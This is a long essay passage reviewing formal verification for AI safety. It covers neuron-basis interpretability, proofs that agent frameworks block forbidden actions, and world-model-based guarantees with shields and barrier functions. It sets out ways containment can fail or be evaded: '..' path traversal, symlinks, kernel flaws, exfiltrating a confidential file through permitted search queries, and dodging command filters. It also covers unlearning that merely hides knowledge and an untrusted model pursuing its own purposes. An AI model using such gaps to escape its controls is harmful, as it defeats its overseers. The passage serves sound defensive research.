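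In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the evidence for superposition was misread. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about another 7 per cent have two related functions. Many functions that seem unrelated turn out to be connected. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single function.

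Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more measurements for a related mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neurons in the active experts to zero for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages a neuron would respond to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

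*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Its effect is the same in both cases, although the contexts that activate it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

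These findings do help with one source of error in a proof. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the network, so a proof based on it would have to bound the difference. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder at one layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Neurons are part of the network, so describing the network in terms of them adds no such error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) had already found that explanations built from neurons need be no more complicated than those built from autoencoders. And if agents can describe neurons automatically, people would not have to write the explanation of a large model by hand.

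But the new measurements are averages, and a proof needs limits that hold for every input it covers, or at least a count of the exceptions. The 92.2 per cent of activations that Tigges and colleagues removed are individually weak and usually unimportant, but a proof that ignored them would have to show that they cannot add up to something harmful. This is the same problem as with structureless errors, with far more terms. Similarly, a description such as "responds to mentions of Colorado" may predict a neuron's behaviour very well, but a verifier needs an inequality that relates the neuron's output to its inputs.

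Larger models also need more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 models with the same 2.9 per cent limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. An explanation of a 500-token reply from the largest model would have to account for about 143 million neuron activations, before considering any other prompt.

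The choice of prompts also matters. Part of the original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Ordinary text contains few such situations, so a neuron's rare second function could matter a great deal for safety but hardly affect the averages.

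In the small networks, the difficulty lies in limiting the combined effect of many approximately understood parts, which suggests that a lack of readable parts is not the main obstacle. Researchers understood every important part of the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, yet none of the shorter proofs guaranteed accuracy above 70 per cent for networks that were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In the 432-parameter network, knowing what five units do did not yield a competitive estimate of its accuracy. Readable neurons would make it easier to find explanations of large models, but there is no evidence yet that they make it easier to limit these combined effects.

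Explanations of a network may be more useful for work that does not need a proof. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviour in a modified model, though they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, seem to hide it instead. Anyone who claims that such a model lacks a dangerous capability would have to address this evidence.

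The largest companies are moving towards work of this kind. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team used to aim at a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants to monitor activations directly. Such monitoring, like reading a chain of thought, gives evidence about one run at a time.

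## Proving that the software around a model blocks forbidden actions

None of these methods can guarantee that a large language model will never choose a harmful action. But the model can affect the outside world only through the software around it, which is ordinary code, and engineers have been proving properties of such code for decades. They can therefore prove that this software lets only permitted requests take effect, whatever the model requests.

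Safety devices in other industries work on the same principle. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the examples of a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails, and pressure relief valves, which open at a set pressure regardless of its cause. Both work even if the rest of the plant is malfunctioning.

### A model that may request anything

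Moon and Varshney propose containment verification for agentic frameworks, the programs that connect a model to files, tools and networks. The framework accepts a fixed set of typed actions. A request to read a file, for example, might consist of the label "read" and a path. The framework has no code for carrying out a request that doesn't fit any of the types.

The proof replaces the model with a "havoc oracle", a procedure with no body that may return any action. Moon and Varshney wrote theirs in Dafny, the language with an automatic prover that Davis and colleagues also used. Dafny is given only the type of value the oracle returns, so it has to prove that the framework behaves safely for every value of that type. The proof therefore covers models that choose harmful actions deliberately as well as those that do so by mistake, and it still holds if the developer retrains or replaces the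 model.

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a state machine, which has a starting state and rules for moving from one state to another. In state s, an action a produces an event e and a new state s′. The event is what the framework does to the outside world, such as opening a file. If the framework refuses the action, the event has no effect. A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must meet.

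The proof uses two of these machines. An abstract machine, M, describes safe behaviour at the boundary between the agent and the world. A concrete machine, I, describes how the framework operates, including details such as its history and whether it has halted. The theorem assumes that every step of M satisfies M's policy, whatever actions arrive. It also assumes that I refines M, which means that

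- the two machines start in corresponding states;
- if they are in corresponding states and I takes a step in response to some action, M can respond to the same action with a step that produces a corresponding event and leads to a corresponding state;
- if M's step satisfies M's policy, the matching step of I satisfies I's policy.

These assumptions imply that every step of I satisfies I's policy, whatever model chooses the actions. For any sequence of actions a model might produce, the two machines start in corresponding states, so some step of M matches the first step of I. The machines are then in corresponding states again, so some step of M matches the second step of I, and so on. This gives a run of M with the same actions. Every step in that run is safe, because M is safe for all sequences of actions, so every step of I is safe too.

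### A rule about reading files

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent's work as a graph and moves from node to node depending on the chosen action. They gave it an interface with four types of action. Under their policy, the agent may read files only inside a workspace folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps.

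Suppose the workspace is the folder /home/agent/work. In the proof, the file rule is that every path in the framework's record of files read begins with the workspace's path. The record is empty at the start, so the rule holds. Now suppose the rule holds after some number of steps, and the model requests /home/agent/work/notes.txt. The framework checks how the path begins, reads the file and adds the path to the record, so the rule still holds. If the model requests /home/agent/keys.txt instead, the check fails, and the framework neither reads the file nor changes the record. Other kinds of action also leave the record unchanged. The rule therefore holds after the next step, and by induction after every step. Being more persuasive or persistent doesn't help the model, since the check doesn't depend on the reasons it gives.

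However, the rule concerns only how a path begins. On most systems ".." stands for the folder above, so the path /home/agent/work/../keys.txt begins with the workspace's path but leads to the file of keys outside it. Unless the framework simplifies paths before checking them, it could open that file without violating the rule. A link inside the workspace that points to a folder outside it would cause the same problem. These security bugs are well known, but the prover can't detect them because the program does what the rule requires.

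Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specification and the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, while Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the formal descriptions and repaired proofs that Dafny rejected. The researchers did four runs on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny verified every path through each agent's graph, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

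An AI model that can see a program may write a specification that merely describes what the program already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety rules, and compared the results with runs in which it could see the code. They also tested each specification with two deliberately broken versions of the proof, one with most of its content removed and one with a plausible mistake added by an AI model. Dafny had to reject both before the original could go forward.

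These tests missed a serious gap in the document agent's specification. The agent had a list of documents it was allowed to read, but the template for the safety rules covered only files and tools. When the AI model did not have access to the code, it treated each document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools in effect covered documents. When it had access to the code, it did not count documents as tools and left the record of tool calls permanently empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was then true only because there were none, and the proof placed no limit on which documents the agent could read. Both specifications passed every test, and Dafny accepted both proofs. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one state the agent can reach.

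### Where a verified framework can still fail

The trusted base of such a proof includes the policy, the definitions of which states and events correspond, the Dafny verifier, the compiler that turns the verified program into Python, and the code that converts the model's raw text into typed actions. It excludes the model, its training and its prompts. When Moon and Varshney ran the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones. Their guarantee applies to this compiled program, so it would not cover a company that kept using the original PocketFlow.

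The largest assumption is effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect available to the agent must go through the typed actions. For example, the agent must have no other way to reach the network, even through a bug in the operating system. Such bugs are hard to rule out. In April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that gives an ordinary program full control of the machine and had existed for nearly a decade. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole process can do. Sandboxes have bugs too, but an attacker would then need to get past both the framework and the sandbox.

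Moon and Varshney identify three ways for a deployment to fail: the proof may fail, an effect may bypass the modelled interface, or the policy may omit something important. A failed proof is the least worrying, because Dafny reports it and the developer knows not to rely on the result. In the other two cases, the proof is valid but the deployment is still unsafe.

Anthropic disclosed a failure of effect exclusivity in September 2026. During cybersecurity tests, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A proof about the test software that assumed no such connection existed would not have prevented this. Effect exclusivity depends on how each machine is configured, so it needs checking for every deployment and after every configuration change.

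Gaps in the policy can be hard to spot because actions that are each permitted can do harm in combination. Suppose an agent may read a confidential file and may also send queries to an approved search engine. It could put the file's contents into a query without breaking either rule. The framework keeps a record of what the agent has read, so a policy could block searches after the agent opens a confidential file. But someone has to think of that rule, and it would also block many harmless searches.

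Policies of this kind cannot prevent some harms. A framework can check the recipient of a message but not whether the message is honest, because honesty depends on what the message means. A permitted action may also have damaging effects later, and ruling those out requires a model of the action's consequences.

### Other ways to check an agent

Several other systems place checks around an agent, but they verify different things. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses a language model to write code that enforces a safety policy, and verifies that code. *AgentSpec* (2025) checks actions while the agent runs, using rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can make the system ask the user to confirm a financial transaction above a certain amount. CaMeL (2025) runs the agent's program through an interpreter that controls where information may flow, which addresses the problem of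 the confidential file more directly. According to Moon and Varshney, all three verify something alongside the framework, whereas containment verification covers the framework itself.

Runtime monitoring is easier to adopt. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring was the only approach in production use, although its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. No approach in the survey was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with useful work.

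The survey also describes a "verifier tax". In a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably ensure that tasks were completed safely. This is a practical problem for containment verification too. A framework that blocks every action satisfies almost any prohibition, and one that blocks an action halfway through a task may leave the user worse off. If an agent cancels a customer's old booking and the framework then blocks the new one, the customer is left without a booking even though no forbidden action has occurred.

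### What happens when the agent has a command line

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. Many agents, especially those that write software, have a command line, which amounts to a single action, "run this command". That action can read files, install programs and open network connections. If the policy permits every command, the theorem is still true, but it establishes only that the agent acts by running commands.

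If the policy permits only some commands, the framework has to determine what each command will do from its text. A command can start any program, so no procedure can do this correctly in every case. Simple filters are easy to get around, since a framework that blocks "rm" will still let the agent delete a file with a short Python script.

A developer can replace the command line with narrower actions, such as "search this folder" or "send this draft to the reviewer". This works well for an assistant that handles bookings, but less well for one that writes code, because even "run the tests" executes whatever the agent has put in the tests. For a coding agent, the operating system has to enforce the limits, because it handles every attempt to open a file or a connection, whichever program makes it. A proof would then have to cover at least the part of the operating system that keeps programs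 apart.

### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

The microkernel seL4 is a precedent for such a proof. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and lets programs communicate. seL4's developers published their proof in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Few companies could afford that much work for software that changes every week.

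Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would make proofs easier to produce, because a proof checker rejects any hallucinated proof and the model can try again. He added that AI increases the need for proofs, since people would otherwise have to review all the code it writes. The argument has held up well despite the bug in Lean's kernel.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The proofs are in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and a typical compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. While attempting the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing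 had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Comparing the two projects by line counts and person-years exaggerates the progress, because they proved different things. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. For most of the libraries, Claude proved only that the program exits normally, so a library that calculated every answer wrongly could pass. OpenNET mentions one stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

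The proofs are limited by more than the 64-megabyte cap on inputs. EconoTimes reports that they cover 239 entry points, small test programs that call a library in particular ways. An application that calls the same library differently may trigger a bug outside the proof. The proofs also apply to programs running in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set.

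Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor, including the code it uses from the standard C library. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is about the compiled program, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

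Proofs like these could support effect exclusivity for agents. For example, a memory error in a library that reads web pages might let a malicious page take control of the framework and bypass its typed actions. A proof that the library has no memory errors rules out this attack, though it doesn't show that the library reads pages correctly.

Researchers are also considering proofs for the wider infrastructure behind AI. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes an expert survey, published by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving in June 2026, on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It covers the systems that developers use for training and research as well as those they deploy, and predicts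 that AI coding agents will make it affordable to verify many components that were previously too expensive. It also acknowledges that verification cannot remove every risk.

### Specifications are now the scarcer part

As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification itself. No program can compare a specification with what people wanted unless they have already written that down precisely somewhere else.

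Anthropic's project avoided this problem by starting from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. OpenNET reports that software converted these tests into formal specifications.

Most rules for agents apply less widely than "don't crash". For an agent that pays a company's invoices, the framework might require that the supplier is on an approved list, that the amount matches an invoice, and that nobody has already paid the invoice. Proving that a program enforces these rules should be fairly easy. But the agent could still pay a fake invoice in an approved supplier's name, or send a real supplier's payment to a fraudster's bank account. Adding rules against this requires knowing how the company confirms a change of bank details, which an AI system given only the code can't learn.

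Using AI to write both the proof and the specification can still be very useful for finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes, some for errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. Tolmach and Klaus think the bugs are real and welcome the result, but they point out that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells help with specifications, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the empty rule in Moon and Varshney's experiment supports it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology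 but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

AI systems can help write specifications, though less reliably than they write proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that when language models translate rules from ordinary language into formal ones, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. In *SecGoal*'s (2026) experiments, large models could often find the passages about security in documents that describe communication protocols, but they had trouble picking out the goals that can be stated formally. The method also doesn't supply assumptions that the documents leave unstated, which a full security analysis may need.

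*Specula* (2026) is more encouraging. It presents a system in which AI agents write formal specifications of system software and check the software against them without human help. Its developers argue that careful design can make the process reliable even though the individual agents are not. This may work best when the code and its documentation already contain most of the intended behaviour. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that turning human intentions into machine-checkable rules for overseeing AI is not yet an engineering discipline.

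Developers can at least test a specification before they rely on it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends reviewing the specification carefully and fuzzing it. For the file rule, a developer could generate thousands of odd paths, use the operating system to find which file each one leads to, and look for any that satisfy the rule but lead outside the workspace. This search would soon find a path containing "..". It is much less likely to reveal that the approved list includes a tool that can send files to strangers, because the developer would have to know to look for that.

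## Proving safety against a mathematical model of the world

A verified framework can stop an agent from sending commands to a power station, but if the agent's job is to run the station, someone has to work out what each command will do. That requires a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions change its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes requiring developers of the most dangerous AI systems to prove those systems safe relative to such a model.

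### A model, a specification and a verifier

In this proposal, a safety specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier issues a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world that the mathematical model describes. Without a world model, a proof can cover only what the system outputs. For example, the proofs about the prototype aircraft networks show that a network advises a hard right turn in certain encounters. Proving that the two aircraft miss each other would require a model of how both fly.

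Formally, the system is a policy π, which chooses each action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification φ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates φ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

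The model returns a set of distributions because some things have no reliable probabilities. For example, no one can reliably predict where a pedestrian will walk next, but a model can include every path a person could take at running speed. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for all of them. The guarantee then applies whichever of these paths the pedestrian takes, but it may require a self-driving car to stand still whenever people are close.

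Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
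| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have all audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
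| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

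Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because people can read the few hundred lines of a proof checker instead of the proof. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

Most of what AI companies now call world models would rank low on this scale. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that they learn to predict what usually happens. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer also needs to know about causes, such as what will happen to a particular car if visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. The assumptions behind the predictions are usually left out of the model, so nobody can check them.

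Errors in the model also weaken any guarantee proved against it. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the policy should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand.

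### A robot on a slippery floor

A shield is a program that sits between a controller and the machine it controls, and blocks any move that the world model shows to be too risky. Consider a robot on a grid of three rows and three columns, which starts in the left column and has to reach the right one. The bottom cell of the middle column is a stairwell, which it must never enter. The floor slopes, so whenever the robot tries to move to a neighbouring cell, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and slides one cell down with probability 0.1. (If there is a wall below, it stays put.)

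Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever falling into the stairwell that any strategy can achieve from cell s. V is 1 for the stairwell itself and 0 for the right column, where the task ends. It is also 0 for the left column, because the robot can move up and down there forever. The risk of an action a is then

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the cells s′ in which the robot might end up. From the centre cell, any move has a 0.1 chance of ending in the stairwell, and a move to the right has no other danger, so V is 0.1. From the top of the middle column, a move to the right goes wrong only if the robot slides to the centre and then slides again, so V is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The table shows what a shield with a limit of 2 per cent would do.

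| Cell | Move | Chance of falling on this move | Risk, with the best moves afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Right | 0 | 0.9% | Permit |
| Middle left | Right | 0 | 9% | Block |
| Middle left | Up | 0 | 0 | Permit |
| Bottom left | Right | 90% | 90% | Block |
| Top middle | Right | 0 | 1% | Permit |
| Top middle | Down | 0 | 10% | Block |

The robot therefore has to cross along the top row. A filter that checked only the next move would also let it cross from the middle left, since that move can't end in the stairwell. But every move after that would probably carry a risk of at least 10 per cent. If the robot slides to the centre anyway, all its moves exceed the limit, so the shield needs a fallback rule, such as permitting only the least risky ones.

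Limiting the risk of each move does not limit the total risk. Each crossing has a 1 per cent risk of a fall, but if someone keeps returning the robot to the start, the chance of at least one fall in 100 crossings is 63 per cent. The designer can instead cap the total risk added over the whole run, counting how much each move raises the risk above the lowest available from that cell. Moving right from the top left adds 0.9 per cent, because the robot could have stayed safely in the left column. A cap of 5 per cent allows five such moves and keeps the chance of a fall during the run to at most 5 per cent.

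Like a proof about a verified framework, this guarantee holds whatever controller chooses the moves. But it depends on the robot's sensors reporting the right cell and on the floor being as slippery as the model assumes. If the true chance of sliding is 0.2, a crossing carries a 4 per cent risk, twice the limit, and the shield will still permit it.

### Barrier functions

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a shield cannot list every state. Control engineers use barrier functions instead. Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at speed v, the wall is at distance d, and the brakes can slow the robot by at least a metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, so define

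h = d − v²/2a

As long as h is at least zero, the robot can still stop in time. The shield does not intervene while h is positive, and it applies full braking when h reaches zero. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as d, so h never becomes negative and the robot never hits the wall. At 4 metres per second with a = 2, the shield has to start braking 4 metres from the wall. (A real controller acts at intervals, so it needs some margin.) If ice halves the braking power, the robot needs 8 metres to stop and crashes.

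When chance is involved, the certificate is a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is then at most the function's value in the starting state. The values of V in the grid form such a certificate for the robot's best strategy. For example, V is 0.01 at the top of the middle column, and its average after a move to the right is also 0.01 (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1).

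Finding a barrier function is much harder than checking one. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates for systems too complex to analyse by hand. A small, trusted program would then check the certificates. The check has to cover a whole region of states, so it is subject to the same limits as other proofs about neural networks, but a certificate can be far smaller than the model whose actions it covers.

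### When nobody knows which model is right

The shield above relies on its designers knowing how slippery the floor is. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, favours keeping many theories of the world and weighting them by how well they fit the data. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues developed bounds on the probability of harm across all the theories that remain plausible.

Suppose the chance of sliding is 5, 10 or 30 per cent under three different theories. The risk of a crossing is then 0.25, 1 or 9 per cent. The theories start with equal weights, and the robot slides once in 20 test moves. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of these results under that theory, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are 58, 41 and 1 per cent.

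The weighted average of the three risks is 0.65 per cent, below the limit of 2 per cent. But if the third theory is true, the actual risk is 9 per cent, about 14 times the average. In general, if the true theory has weight w, the actual risk is at most the average divided by w. For the third theory this bound is 62 per cent, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

A more cautious rule uses the highest risk given by any theory whose weight is above some cut-off. If the true theory starts with weight w, the chance that its weight ever falls to δw or below is at most δ. When the true theory gives an observation probability p and the weighted average over all theories is q, Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's weight by p/q, and so multiplies the reciprocal of that weight by q/p. Observations occur with the probabilities the true theory gives them, so the average of q/p is at most 1.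 The reciprocal therefore does not increase on average, and the theorem behind probabilistic barrier functions applies to it.

With δ = 0.05 and starting weights of one third, the cut-off is 1.7 per cent. The third theory falls below it, so the worst remaining risk is 1 per cent and the shield permits the crossing. If the designer chose δ = 0.01 instead, the cut-off would be 0.33 per cent. The third theory would still count, and the shield would block the crossing until more data came in.

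The cut-off depends on how much weight the true theory had at the start, which nobody knows. If that weight was one in a million, the cut-off for δ = 0.05 would have to be 5 in 100 million. So many alarming theories might stay above that cut-off that the shield would block almost everything. If the true theory was not on the list, there is no bound.

The method also requires exact weights, a definition of harm, and a probability of harm from every theory. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian calculation is usually infeasible, and suggest training neural networks to approximate the weights. The approximation should become accurate with enough computation, but a bound that holds only in the limit gives little protection to someone who has to decide now whether to permit an action.

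### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no engineered system in the physical world has a guarantee of the kind proposed. Self-driving cars, for example, do not come with proofs that they won't crash. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but only against bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so the verification did not address the other four fifths.

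Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later used better theory to cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. However, those engineers used estimates and safety margins, so the example is better evidence for modelling than for proof.

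Biology and society may be too complex to model at all. Dickson considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, which would seem to require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

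A comment on Dickson's article objects that the proposal was narrower, for example a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, later explained that such a machine would check each order against a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. Other supporters suggest a deliberately strict test that would reject any virus whose proteins might let it enter a human cell, but would also reject some useful gene therapies. A list is feasible, but people have to decide what goes on it, so the proof covers only the machine. Dickson's reading had some basis, because Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI system that would verify that the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence is below a set limit.

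Supporters and critics disagree less than they seem to about modelling society. Dickson points out that nobody could model every use of a chatbot's reply, or even define misinformation precisely. Supporters concede that natural language is too open for this method and that the method suits power grids and supply chains better. Critics object that supporters then cite narrow systems like these as evidence of feasibility, but general-purpose AI as the reason for urgency.

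Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the present. As an example of how much data that could take, Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. Supporters reply that a safety proof can use ranges instead of exact values. The braking example needs only a lower limit on the power of the brakes, not the state of every brake pad. But ranges widen over time. A person who can run at 3 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 30 metres after ten seconds. Supporters therefore propose proving safety over short periods and adding a simple backup controller. The shield then only has to verify that the backup could still make the system safe after the next step.

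Dickson expected AI to be a major help with all this only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. AI has become useful for proofs sooner than that, but Dickson had already accepted that it would probably help there, and considered modelling and specification the harder part. Recent evidence on AI-written specifications is mixed, so this part of the objection still has some force.

A valid proof may also describe a different machine from the one in front of the user. Dickson thinks confirming that the two match would take continuous physical inspection. Ammann lists confirming the match as an open problem and hopes cryptography and supply-chain security will help.

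One of Hatfield-Dodds's three further objections is that the weights of large models are far too complicated to verify. Supporters largely agree, and want to verify a model's proposed actions instead. As with proof-carrying code, a gatekeeper would reject any action that came without a proof. An untrusted model could still choose among the acceptable actions, perhaps for its own purposes. Supporters suggest requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so that the model can only give that answer or refuse.

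Another objection is that a world model just moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time listing specific threats. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a backup if the model's predictions fail. The guarantee is conditional on the model and the monitor checks that condition, so critics go too far when they treat the monitor as an admission that the guarantee is worthless. But a monitor can't prevent an accident that is the first sign of an error in the model.

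Finally, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the world can rely on AI tools that only solve well-defined problems. A user can ask such a tool for the best next action, carry it out and ask again, so a simple loop is enough to turn the tool into an agent. Omohundro accepts that this is easy and concludes that important infrastructure must refuse any action that lacks a proof.

### The claim that proof is the only way

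Omohundro's conclusion is part of a stronger position that he and Max Tegmark set out in 2023 in *Provably Safe Systems*. Its subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable AGI (AI that can match people at most tasks). Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety probably has weaknesses, and that a powerful enough AI will find them.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the proofs to extend down to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their chips. Under the plan, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof based on physics, and guarantees for larger systems would follow from those for their parts. A device would erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. In some systems, ordinary verified programs would replace neural networks entirely.

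Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, claim less. They describe their approach as part of a portfolio that also includes testing, and accept that it may not be the only way to get quantitative guarantees. The commenter on Dickson's article considers his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro fairly reasonable, but says he wrongly assumes the later proposal is much the same.

Omohundro's argument gives a reason to want proofs, but it does not show that they are possible. It also applies to the proofs themselves, because an AI that could find every weakness in a system would also look for weaknesses in the world model, including physical effects that the model leaves out.

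### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is a £59 million programme at Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which frontier AI models would help experts build a world model, search for proofs and train a controller that was easy to verify. The programme aimed to show that such a controller could outperform existing operations in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple hoped that this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

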